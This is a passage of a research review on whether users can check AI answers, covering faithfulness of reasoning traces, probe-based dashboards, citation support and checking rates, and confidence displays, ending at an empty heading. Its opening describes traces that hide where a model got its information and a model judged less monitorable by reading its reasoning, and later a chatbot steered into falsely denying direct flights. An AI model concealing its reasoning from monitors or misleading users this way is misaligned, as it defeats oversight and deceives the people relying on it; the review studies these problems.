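The case for trusting traces is stronger when a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) points out that the hints in Anthropic's tests were so simple that a model could use them without writing out any steps. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, gave models maths problems they couldn't solve unaided, along with clues that took varying amounts of work to decipher. One clue described the answer as a number plus the length of a line of Latin. In 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex to use without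 written reasoning, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps in deciphering it.

A trace can meet that standard and still be wrong about where the model got its information. In METR's illustration, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This passes because the calculation is visible, even though the numbers came from the clue. Such a trace is very useful for monitoring a model for suspicious behaviour. When METR had another model read the traces without seeing the clues, it detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, with false alarms in 3.8% of the rest. But a trace like this would mislead a user who wants to know what the answer was based on.

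Models also differ in how much their answers depend on their written steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this one step at a time in 16 models. For general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), 74–88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on the sixth, a set of medical questions. A doctor would therefore have less reason than a mathematician to rely on o4-mini's written steps.

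Better models won't necessarily have more revealing traces. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that others were less able to detect problems by reading its reasoning. This doesn't show that the explanations users see have become less accurate. But Gizmodo recalls that OpenAI researchers had co-authored a paper the year before calling readable reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared Astra's design would encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning people can't read at all.

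### What users see

Most of these studies examine full traces, which many users never see. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead. A summary can match the trace and still misdescribe the model's computation, if the trace itself was wrong. It can also omit the one sentence that mattered. For example, if traces mention a decisive hint 70% of the time, which is close to Young's average, and summaries keep half of those mentions, users learn of the hint in only 35% of cases. The half is a made-up figure, because Young didn't test summaries.

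Young compared traces with the final answers that users read. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select an answer, not to report what had influenced them, and a short reply left little room for that. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer will usually see no sign of the hint.

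### Showing users a measurement

Another approach is to measure something inside the model and show users the result. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a display beside the chat that shows what the chatbot seems to have inferred about its user. It lists the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage that updates during the conversation.

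To build it, the researchers had language models play users with known characteristics, then trained simple classifiers (*linear probes*) to identify those characteristics from the internal activity of the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B. At their best, the probes correctly classified 94–98% of the synthetic conversations held back for testing. Real users may be harder to classify.

A reading can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information. The researchers therefore changed the chatbot's internal state, for instance from "adolescent" to "older adult", and asked GPT-4 to match the resulting replies to the two groups. With 30 questions for each characteristic, it succeeded 93–100% of the time. In one alarming case, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's status to low.

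Users can make such changes themselves. If the dashboard shows "female", they can set it to "male", and the chatbot regenerates its reply. Changing the setting is much closer to Shneiderman's idea of control than reading an explanation, because users can see which inferences affect the answer.

Nineteen people tried the dashboard, most of them students or researchers with a background in science or technology. They appreciated seeing the readings, which helped them expose biased behaviour and feel more in control. The study assessed how accurate the readings were and how people reacted to them, so it doesn't show whether the display helps people reject wrong answers.

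The readings are also less direct than they look. To read the user's gender, for example, the system adds the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation and reads the model's internal state at that point. The added sentence may prompt a guess that the model wouldn't otherwise have made. The probes that were best at reading a characteristic also weren't the best at changing it, so the researchers trained a second set for the controls.

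Natural language autoencoders, a newer research tool, translate a model's internal states into sentences. They are trained to produce text from which the original state can be reconstructed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* warns against treating this text as a report of the model's reasoning, since a sentence that identifies a state doesn't necessarily explain what the state does. A dashboard built on this method would need to be tested as TalkTuner was, by changing the state and checking whether the answer changes.

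### A proof and a job application

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to prove that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*. It replies that *n*² + *n* equals *n*(*n* + 1), that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, and that any multiple of an even number is even. The student can check each step, and together the steps prove the claim, even if the model memorized the proof or worked backward from the conclusion.

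The steps do have to be sound. Barez and colleagues describe traces in which a model calculates one side of a triangle as 16 and later, without comment, uses the correct value of 13. The final answer is right, but a student who followed the written steps wouldn't reach it. A proof with that gap would need repair even if it faithfully reflected the computation.

Suppose an employer uses a chatbot to recommend which of 200 applicants to interview. It rejects a 58-year-old woman and says the reason is that she has never used the company's accounting software. The employer can confirm this from her CV. But if she asks whether her age counted against her, this doesn't answer her question, because the model might have recommended a 30-year-old who had also never used the software.

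The lack of any mention of her age in the reasoning doesn't help much either. Suppose age decided 20 of every 100 rejections, and the model mentioned it in 25% of those cases, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints. Of the 95 rejections that didn't mention age, 15 would still have depended on it. The lack of a mention would therefore lower the probability that age decided a rejection only from 20% to 16%. With the 75% rate that Young found for DeepSeek-R1, it would fall to about 6%. Either rate could be wrong for age, because a hint about an exam answer is different from a bias against older applicants. If the reasoning did cite her age as a reason, that would be a much clearer warning.

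A better test is to change only her age. The employer could run all 200 applications twice, once with dates that suggest a younger applicant and once with dates that suggest an older one, with the same experience and qualifications. Suppose the recommendation changes for 30 applicants, and the younger version gets the interview in 27 of those cases. If age made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

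The employer could also test the reason the model gave. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a test that changes the factors a model cited as decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. If the model still rejects the woman after the employer adds the accounting software to her CV, the missing software wasn't enough to explain the decision.

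Human recruiters can also give reasons that aren't their real ones. Barez and colleagues answer this objection by noting that people's claims in critical fields can be checked against other evidence, and that it is acceptable to inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be wrong with a person's thoughts. It is also easier to test a model repeatedly, because a recruiter who read the same 200 applications twice would probably remember many of them.

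But the employer has to run these tests. The applicant has only the rejection and the reason that came with it.

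## Whether users check citations, and whether the citations hold up

The rejected applicant can't rerun the model, but if the rejection cited a line in her CV, she could check whether the model had misread it. Chatbots with web search offer something similar when they attach a link or a numbered citation to a claim. A citation makes an answer easier to question only if the cited page supports the claim and the user looks at it, and neither is certain.

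Many people now get AI answers without asking for them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran the same 11,372 Google searches in seven countries. Google returned an AI-written answer for 49% of the searches phrased as questions and 51% of those about health.

### What counts as support

The worst citations point to sources that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023), a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted fictitious rulings generated by an AI system. Anyone who looked up those rulings would have found nothing. A citation to a real page that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch, because the link works and the page may be about the right subject.

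Researchers who audit citations usually compare each statement in an answer with the passages it cites. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures for this. Coverage, or recall, is the share of statements that have support, and precision is the share of citations that provide it. If an answer makes ten statements, eight of them have one citation each, and six of those citations hold up, coverage is 60% and precision is 75%. A developer could raise precision to 100% by deleting the two bad citations, but four statements would still lack support.

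Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited AI search engines in this way in 2023. Biswas and Lin list this audit among several studies that found citations that don't reliably support the specific claim. AI search engines have changed a lot since then, but the same kinds of failure still occur. Martin-Boyle and colleagues mention links that are too coarse to show which passage matters, mistakes in combining several sources, and invented statements. An answer might cite two relevant pages but combine a fact from each into a conclusion that appears in neither.

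The experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) used a much looser test of support. The researchers built a website that sent ChatGPT's finished answer to a search service and attached the top results as citations. They counted these citations as valid only because the search had returned them, even though a page can be highly relevant to an answer and still contradict it.

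### From a sentence to its passage

One claim in *Show me the evidence*, the study of AI-supported fact-checking, shows how a sentence can misrepresent its source. According to the claim, a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The claim comes from a meme that misquotes a longer passage. In the original, a badly placed windmill may never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

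Suppose a chatbot makes a claim about windmills in general and links to a text that supports it only for badly placed windmills. If the link is broken, the user at least knows that the claim has no visible support. If the link works, the user has to find the relevant sentence, which could be anywhere in a long document, and then notice that it is narrower than the chatbot's claim.

A quoted excerpt would save the user the search, but someone has to choose where it starts and stops. If it ends before the part about good sites, it gives the wrong impression even though every word is genuine, much as the meme did. The user would need the surrounding text to discover this, and even a complete quotation shows only what the source says. To find out whether the source is right, the user needs other evidence, such as an analysis of how much energy it takes to make turbines and how much they generate.

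Software that matches claims to passages can also make mistakes. The AI system in the fact-checking study correctly judged the windmill claim false, but with only 31% certainty. One of its documents had a headline that began "No, a professor didn't say" and then quoted the claim. The system's explanation listed the match between the quoted words and the claim as a reason to be less certain that the claim was false, even though those words were part of a denial. A display that highlighted only the quoted words would have made the claim look well supported.

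Software has to find a claim in an AI answer before it can match the claim to a passage or warn the user that it has no support. PaperTrail, a system built by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, splits papers and AI answers into separate claims. In a test on one set of biomedical texts, its method found 88% of the claims that people had marked. On a second set it found 62%, but another language model had produced the reference labels there, and they were probably less reliable.

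### How often people look

Ding and colleagues invited 303 people to ask ten questions of their own on the website and rate each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer was at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Citations appeared as numbers, and participants could see the web address by moving the mouse over the number. Some participants saw addresses that matched their question, while others saw addresses chosen at random from those for earlier participants' questions.

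People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones.

Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42.1%) checked at least one, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Checking meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. The address is often enough to show that a citation came from someone else's question, but it wouldn't show that a page with a sensible address contradicts the answer.

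When people checked random citations, they gave the answers an average rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so random citations seem to have lost their advantage once people looked at them. However, this comparison includes fewer than 193 answers. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of distrust, but they can't tell from their data whether people looked because they were already suspicious or became suspicious after seeing an odd address.

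The lower overall trust in random citations is also harder to explain than it seems, because a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one until someone moved the mouse over its number. The difference must come from the few answers that people checked, from later answers shown to people who had already seen an irrelevant address, or from chance differences between the groups. If it came from later answers, a single check could have made people more cautious for the rest of the session.

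Li and Aral found no such penalty for bad references in a much larger experiment with 4,927 adults, a sample representative of the US population. Participants read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Adding references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Invalid references, some of them invented or broken, had the same effect as valid ones.

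The equal ratings suggest that most people didn't notice the bad references or didn't mind them, but Li and Aral don't report asking. Participants who saw references clicked more and spent more time on each task than those who saw the same AI answer without references, but their trust didn't depend on whether the references were good. The experiment used the same answer across conditions, so it shows unjustified trust in references rather than acceptance of false answers. References increased trust more among people without a college degree.

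People who trusted the answers more also clicked more, whereas Ding and colleagues' theory of checking predicts the opposite. The difference may lie in what people were doing. On Ding and colleagues' website, hovering over a citation number showed only where the citation led. A person who clicks on a search result may just want to read more, so a company shouldn't assume that every click on a source is an attempt to verify the answer.

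Click rates are low in other experiments too. *Show me the evidence* reports that participants opened at least one source about 7% of the time in an earlier experiment with health questions, and 22–28% of the time in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues. If sources still reduced reliance on wrong answers in the 2025 experiment, people may have been reacting to the names of the sources, which the researchers had chosen for their quality. A chatbot that attached an equally respectable name to a false claim could increase reliance on that claim.

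People describe themselves as more careful than this. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of them students and frequent chatbot users. Of these, 67.3% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, 68.0% said they always verify factual content, and only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything.

Some survey respondents may have overstated how often they check, but the survey and the experiments could both be right. The survey asked what people do before acting on an answer, whereas people in an experiment have no reason to act on an answer about the distance to the moon. Respondents might also check by searching the web or drawing on what they know, without opening the chatbot's citations. Pyae found no detectable link between trust and checking (*r* = .01, 95% CI −.15 to .17). Some users seem to check out of habit, even on systems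 they trust. But Pyae measured each attitude with a single survey question, so a weak relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

A company may not learn much from satisfaction scores about whether its users can check answers. In the survey, satisfaction was strongly related to how often people asked the chatbot to improve its answers (*r* = .48) but only weakly to how often they double-checked them (*r* = .21).

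### Half a million exchanges

Biswas and Lin studied how people respond to chatbot answers without an experimenter asking them to rate those answers. They examined 489,283 pairs, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations. Some conversations came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, and others from WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their ChatGPT conversations recorded. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

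In those pairs, 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority. Only 1.33% contained a web address, or 1.46% counting every other kind of preserved link or source. Answers that appealed to an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address (a correlation of 0.03).

Biswas and Lin detected appeals to authority by searching for phrases, and in a small check by hand, only 67% of the detected cases were genuine. That would reduce their figure of 31.9% to about 21%, although the search may also have missed cases. The figure for web addresses doesn't measure what people saw on their screens, because the records of ChatGPT and Gemini conversations leave out the separate data that can hold a citation's source. Perplexity is a search engine known for displaying its sources, yet only 0.5% of its recorded answers contained web addresses,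 compared with 2.5% in WildChat. This difference doesn't mean that Perplexity gives its users fewer sources.

ShareChat's records of Perplexity conversations do include fields for source data. In these records, 10.3% of the chatbot's messages contained wording that resembled a citation, and 39.8% of those messages had no recorded source. This is better evidence of a gap between claimed and available sources, but some sources may have been lost when the conversations were collected.

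Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges that offered something to check. The lower figure in Ding and colleagues' experiment, 9.8%, measures different behaviour. The records behind the 28.7% don't include clicks, so someone who opens a source, reads it and moves on to another question counts as accepting the answer. Typing "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even if the user never opens a source.

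The sample also leaves out every answer that nobody replied to, so it excludes people who read one answer and left, whether they believed it or checked it elsewhere. Sharing may also distort the results, since people could be more likely to publish a conversation in which the chatbot made embarrassing mistakes. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat.

A language model assigned the labels. One person reviewed 200 messages it had labelled as checks and 200 it had labelled as challenges, and agreed with 89% of the check labels and 92% of the challenge labels. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed, or how often two people would agree on a label, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 28.7%.

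After answers with a web address, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 1.73 times as high as after answers without one, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 1.86 times as high. These figures are adjusted for platform, topic, answer length and position in the conversation, but they don't show that links make people more critical, because a user who has just asked for a source is likely to get a link and may still be doubtful. After hedged answers, the ratio of checks to challenges was 1.06 times as high as after other answers overall, and 1.26 times as high in technical help.

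In general, the features of an answer only weakly predicted the user's next message, with a score of 0.551, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The opening topic, the user's purpose and the position in the conversation predicted it somewhat better, with a score of 0.592.

Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, Biswas and Lin found that users in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged the chatbot at least 70.6% of the time. That group included 14.0% of the conversations about technical help, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. Users who follow technical instructions often soon discover whether they work, but they get no such signal from a false sentence in a report.

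After users had checked one answer, they accepted the next one 43.8% of the time, checked again 21.9% of the time and challenged it 17.4% of the time. The remaining messages didn't respond to anything checkable. These figures don't show whether the chatbot had responded to the first check with evidence or had only repeated itself more confidently. Biswas and Lin recommend that product evaluations examine this difference, and warn that fewer follow-up questions wouldn't prove that the chatbot had resolved the user's doubt.

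### Putting the evidence next to the claim

If people rarely follow links, a designer can put the evidence where they are already reading. PaperTrail does this for researchers who ask questions about scientific papers. It matches claims in the AI's answer to claims in the papers, marks any in the answer that have no support, and lists claims from the papers that the answer left out. Ordinary citations can't reveal omissions, which readers in the experiment on moral judgements missed more often than any other flaw.

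Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words, based on four papers about Mars missions. One text compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against criticism. Participants used PaperTrail for one task and a simpler interface for the other, which showed the exact source passage when they clicked a highlight.

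| Average result | Source passages only | PaperTrail | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Similarity of final text to AI draft (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

PaperTrail made people trust the model less, but they didn't edit its text more heavily. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface in about 20 minutes left participants little time for editing. They also suggest that the detailed display may have seemed trustworthy in itself and so offset people's doubts about the model.

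The study can't show whether PaperTrail helped people find mistakes, because nobody scored the final texts for accuracy. The similarity measure counts changed words, regardless of their meaning. Suppose a draft has 180 words after common words such as "the" are removed, and a researcher corrects the one wrong number in it. The similarity would be 0.994, which looks like almost total reliance on the AI even though the text is now correct. A researcher who rewrote every sentence but kept the wrong number would appear far less reliant on it.

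Whether lower trust is an improvement depends on how good the AI's texts were. The simpler interface also showed quoted passages, so the study compared two ways of presenting evidence and didn't test whether quotations are better than plain links. Researchers could test that by planting unsupported claims in the drafts and counting how many of those claims people corrected with links, with quotations and with PaperTrail.

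*Show me the evidence* comes closer to measuring judgement. In this experiment, 208 people each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, together with an AI system's verdict, its certainty and, for two of the three groups, an explanation. Two boxes on the same page opened to reveal the documents that the AI had used. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The AI was right about half of the claims. (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the same experiment as a chapter, so it doesn't provide a second set of results.)

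People looked at the evidence far more often than in the experiments with links. Participants could open both documents for every claim, and 64% of them always did. Only three never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. This gap of almost 38 points is wider than any in the study of exam problems, although the tasks were very different.

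We can't tell how well participants would have done without the documents, because every group had access to them. Participants said they had used this evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than anything else on the page, but the AI's certainty score and their own knowledge may have helped too. Those who chose "do more research" may just have been unsure, without having found the error.

The experiment also can't show that easy access was why so many people opened the documents. Participants were paid to check facts and had only two documents per claim, which is very different from skimming a chatbot's answer at work. In an early version, five volunteers were asked to think aloud as they worked, in sessions of about an hour. The first three often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added the time limit to draw attention back to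 the AI.

Explanations made participants less likely to open all the documents. Without an explanation, 83% did, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The groups with explanations didn't accept significantly more wrong verdicts. Their explanations quoted the documents and described how each passage affected the result, which may have let people check part of the AI's reasoning without opening all the documents.

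The researchers had removed the names of the sources so that people's opinions of publishers wouldn't affect the results. Many participants complained, and some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its format and language. Most often they looked for statistics, and some found a document more credible because it contained numbers. The researchers had told them to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. A chatbot's user has no such assurance, and a page with invented statistics could easily seem credible to someone who judges it this way.

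## Whether uncertainty displays direct users to the errors

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people checked the citations for about one answer in ten. That might be enough if they knew which answers to check. In the beer-review experiment, a confidence score alone was enough to show people where to be careful, but that AI only had to label each review positive or negative. A chatbot writes whole paragraphs, and it is less clear what a confidence score would refer to.

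### Where the signal comes from

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. With multiple-choice questions, researchers can compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and treat the chosen letter's share as the model's confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For trivia questions with short written answers, they gave a version of GPT-4o its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the model's confidence.

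Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question several times. If nine out of ten replies give the deadline as Friday, the confidence is 90%. The software has to recognize when differently worded replies mean the same thing. A bigger problem is that a model can be consistently wrong. If it retrieves last year's notice every time, all ten replies may agree on the wrong date.

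A separate checker can avoid this, such as a second model trained to predict errors or a simple program that compares the date in a refund letter with the delivery record. But somebody has to supply the training data or the records.

The easiest way to show uncertainty is to have the model state its confidence, as a number or in words such as "I'm not sure". Steyvers and colleagues cite research that found these statements less accurate than the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) concluded that language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, which leads people to rely on wrong answers.

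### Calibrated but useless

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers labelled 80% should be correct. If only 65% are, the score is overconfident by 15 points. When there are several labels, researchers average these gaps, giving more weight to labels that cover more answers.

Calibration isn't enough to direct anyone to the errors. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

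| | Confidence shown | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Second chatbot | 98% | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| | 62% | 50 | 31 | 19 |

Both chatbots are perfectly calibrated. But a user with time to check 50 answers would find about 10 of the first chatbot's 20 errors by picking answers at random, and 19 of the second's by checking those marked 62%. Researchers call how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones *discrimination*, and measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first chatbot scores 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and the second scores 0.78.

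### A probable word isn't a true claim

Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, not whether the claim is true. A model that would give the same application deadline every time could still begin its reply with "Applications", "The" or "You". If these are about equally likely, each has a probability of about a third, and a display that highlights improbable tokens would mark a harmless word. The word "Friday" might have a high probability just because deadlines often fall on Fridays, so the display could leave it unmarked even if it is wrong.

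Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested whether highlighting parts of AI-written code helps programmers correct it. Thirty employees of a large technology company each corrected three short Python programs written by OpenAI's Codex model, with up to ten minutes for each. All three programs contained errors. One had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens with the lowest probabilities, and one had highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit.

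To predict the edits, the researchers first asked other programmers to correct the same code, then highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed. In one task, the program added an unwanted "0" to every result. The edit-based method highlighted only that "0", while the probability method highlighted correct words such as "class", "if" and "return".

| Average result | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
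|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests the corrected code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

People finished significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability highlights. They also finished faster with the edit-based highlights than with no highlights, but that difference fell just short of significance (*p* = .066). The differences in accuracy look large but weren't significant, so the study doesn't establish that any highlights led to better code. The probability highlights had no measurable benefit.

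The edit-based highlights also drew on corrections that six people had already made to the same program, which no ordinary product would have. The study therefore shows what a good signal could do, but someone would still have to build a checker that works on new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training one on records of how programmers edit AI suggestions.

### What readers infer from an explanation

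Most chatbots don't display a score, so users have to judge an answer from its wording. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people do this. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

The models' internal confidence had discrimination scores of 0.75 to 0.78, but the readers' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and most of it didn't reach the reader. Readers also tended to overestimate how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had chosen questions with a wide range of confidence levels, and the models were right on only 50–63% of them, so someone used to a more accurate chatbot would naturally guess too high. This choice of questions makes the overconfidence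 harder to interpret, but it doesn't explain the poor discrimination.

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues began the explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever the model's real confidence. People's estimates followed the wording. When the researchers kept only the estimates where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, those estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This is promising, but it is a simulation because nobody used a system whose wording always matched its confidence. We don't know whether people would learn to trust such a system or start ignoring it.

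Knowing that an answer was doubtful also didn't help people find a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answers after reading the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make the participants' answers more accurate. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Most participants didn't know the subject well enough to do better.

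### "I'm not sure, but…"

A warning is more useful to people who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. One group saw answers without hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but…").

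Participants who saw the AI's answers without hedges were right 63.9% of the time. First-person hedges raised this significantly, to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, which wasn't a significant improvement. People who never saw the AI were right 74.2% of the time, so first-person hedges recovered most of the accuracy lost by using this deliberately unreliable system.

This comes close to testing the disagreement between Shneiderman and Muller, since the two hedged groups saw the same wrong answers in different wording. First-person hedges seemed to work better, which doesn't support Shneiderman's preference for impersonal messages, but the two groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly. The clearest difference between them was that the first-person group was less willing to use the system again.

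Kim and colleagues also separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

| Hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedged | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Hedges still helped more on wrong answers than they hurt on right ones, presumably because they prompted people to check, which exposes wrong answers but confirms right ones. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of unhedged ones.

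Random hedges would do less well on a more accurate system. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted as they did in the table, adding a first-person hedge would reduce the number of correct answers by about 2 per 100, and an impersonal one by about 9. The more accurate the model, the more it matters that hedges appear on the doubtful answers.

### Disclaimers, highlights and implied answers

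Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three interventions. They gave 400 people two law-school reasoning questions and two photographs of jars, and asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans each jar held. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, some of it good and some bad, then answered again. One group saw the advice unchanged. The other three saw it with a disclaimer about relying on it, with uncertain tokens highlighted, or with the reasoning but no stated answer, which they had to infer.

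The interventions could reduce overreliance, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, because people also used good advice less. Highlighting tokens had the least effect on reliance, and people liked the highlighted advice less. The implied answer made people better at sticking with their own judgement when they should have, but they took significantly longer. It is more like an interface that makes users think first than an uncertainty display, since it doesn't show which advice is doubtful.

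The disclaimer was the only intervention that improved appropriate reliance, and only on the reasoning questions. This is surprising because the same disclaimer appeared on good and bad advice. It may have made people reread the argument, which would help with a logic question but not with a question about a jar of chickpeas. There were only two reasoning questions, so the result could also depend on which ones the researchers chose. Blanchard and colleagues found in their review that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures organizations use. In one experiment, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't detectably change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

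Bo and colleagues also found that, in some conditions, participants' confidence rose more after they had made the wrong choice between their own answer and the AI's. Someone who has become more confident after a wrong choice has little reason to check it again.

### What people think "85% confident" means

In the newest and largest of these studies, *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked people what they understood by an AI's confidence. They conducted eight interviews, surveyed 1,000 Americans and ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot, Meta AI.

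The people interviewed were between 16 and 29 and used AI at least weekly. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some thought a percentage was the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

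These meanings lead to different behaviour. Suppose a chatbot marks a ten-sentence summary of the application rules "85% confident". Someone who takes this as a probability knows that the whole summary could be wrong. Someone who takes it as the share of sentences that are accurate may expect one or two bad ones and look for those. Someone who thinks the system has checked the summary won't look for errors.

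Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. But many also wanted sources and an explanation of where the number came from.

In the survey, 94.7% of people said they verified chatbot answers some of the time but not always, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. "Some of the time" could mean once a month or nearly every answer, so the figure is compatible with the low rates of checking in the citation experiments. People most often looked for more information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom, but 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence about health, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes.

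In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of one answer, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and came with either no indicator or one of five: a small confidence label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage, a list of sources, or sources with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. All except the plain list of sources could signal high or low confidence, regardless of whether the answer was right.

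On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. The difference between right and wrong answers was almost the same (3.77 and 3.62), so a randomly assigned label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The label's effect did not detectably depend on whether the answer was right. The label generally didn't prompt participants to check the answer themselves, and they had little opportunity to do so from a screenshot.

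Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, trust no longer differed between the types of indicator, and people trusted right answers far more than wrong ones. An indicator adds nothing once people know whether an answer is right, so this result doesn't show whether indicators help earlier, when users are deciding what to do.

Trust fell further after a wrong answer if the display had signalled high confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may therefore be better. But people who had seen a high-confidence signal may have started with more trust to lose. Cautious indicators would also lead some people to reject right answers, which the experiment didn't measure. Participants rated their trust, their impression of the chatbot and how likely they were to use it, but they never had to act on an answer, a limit the researchers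 acknowledge. The experiment therefore can't show whether any indicator reduces overreliance.

### What a useful display has to do

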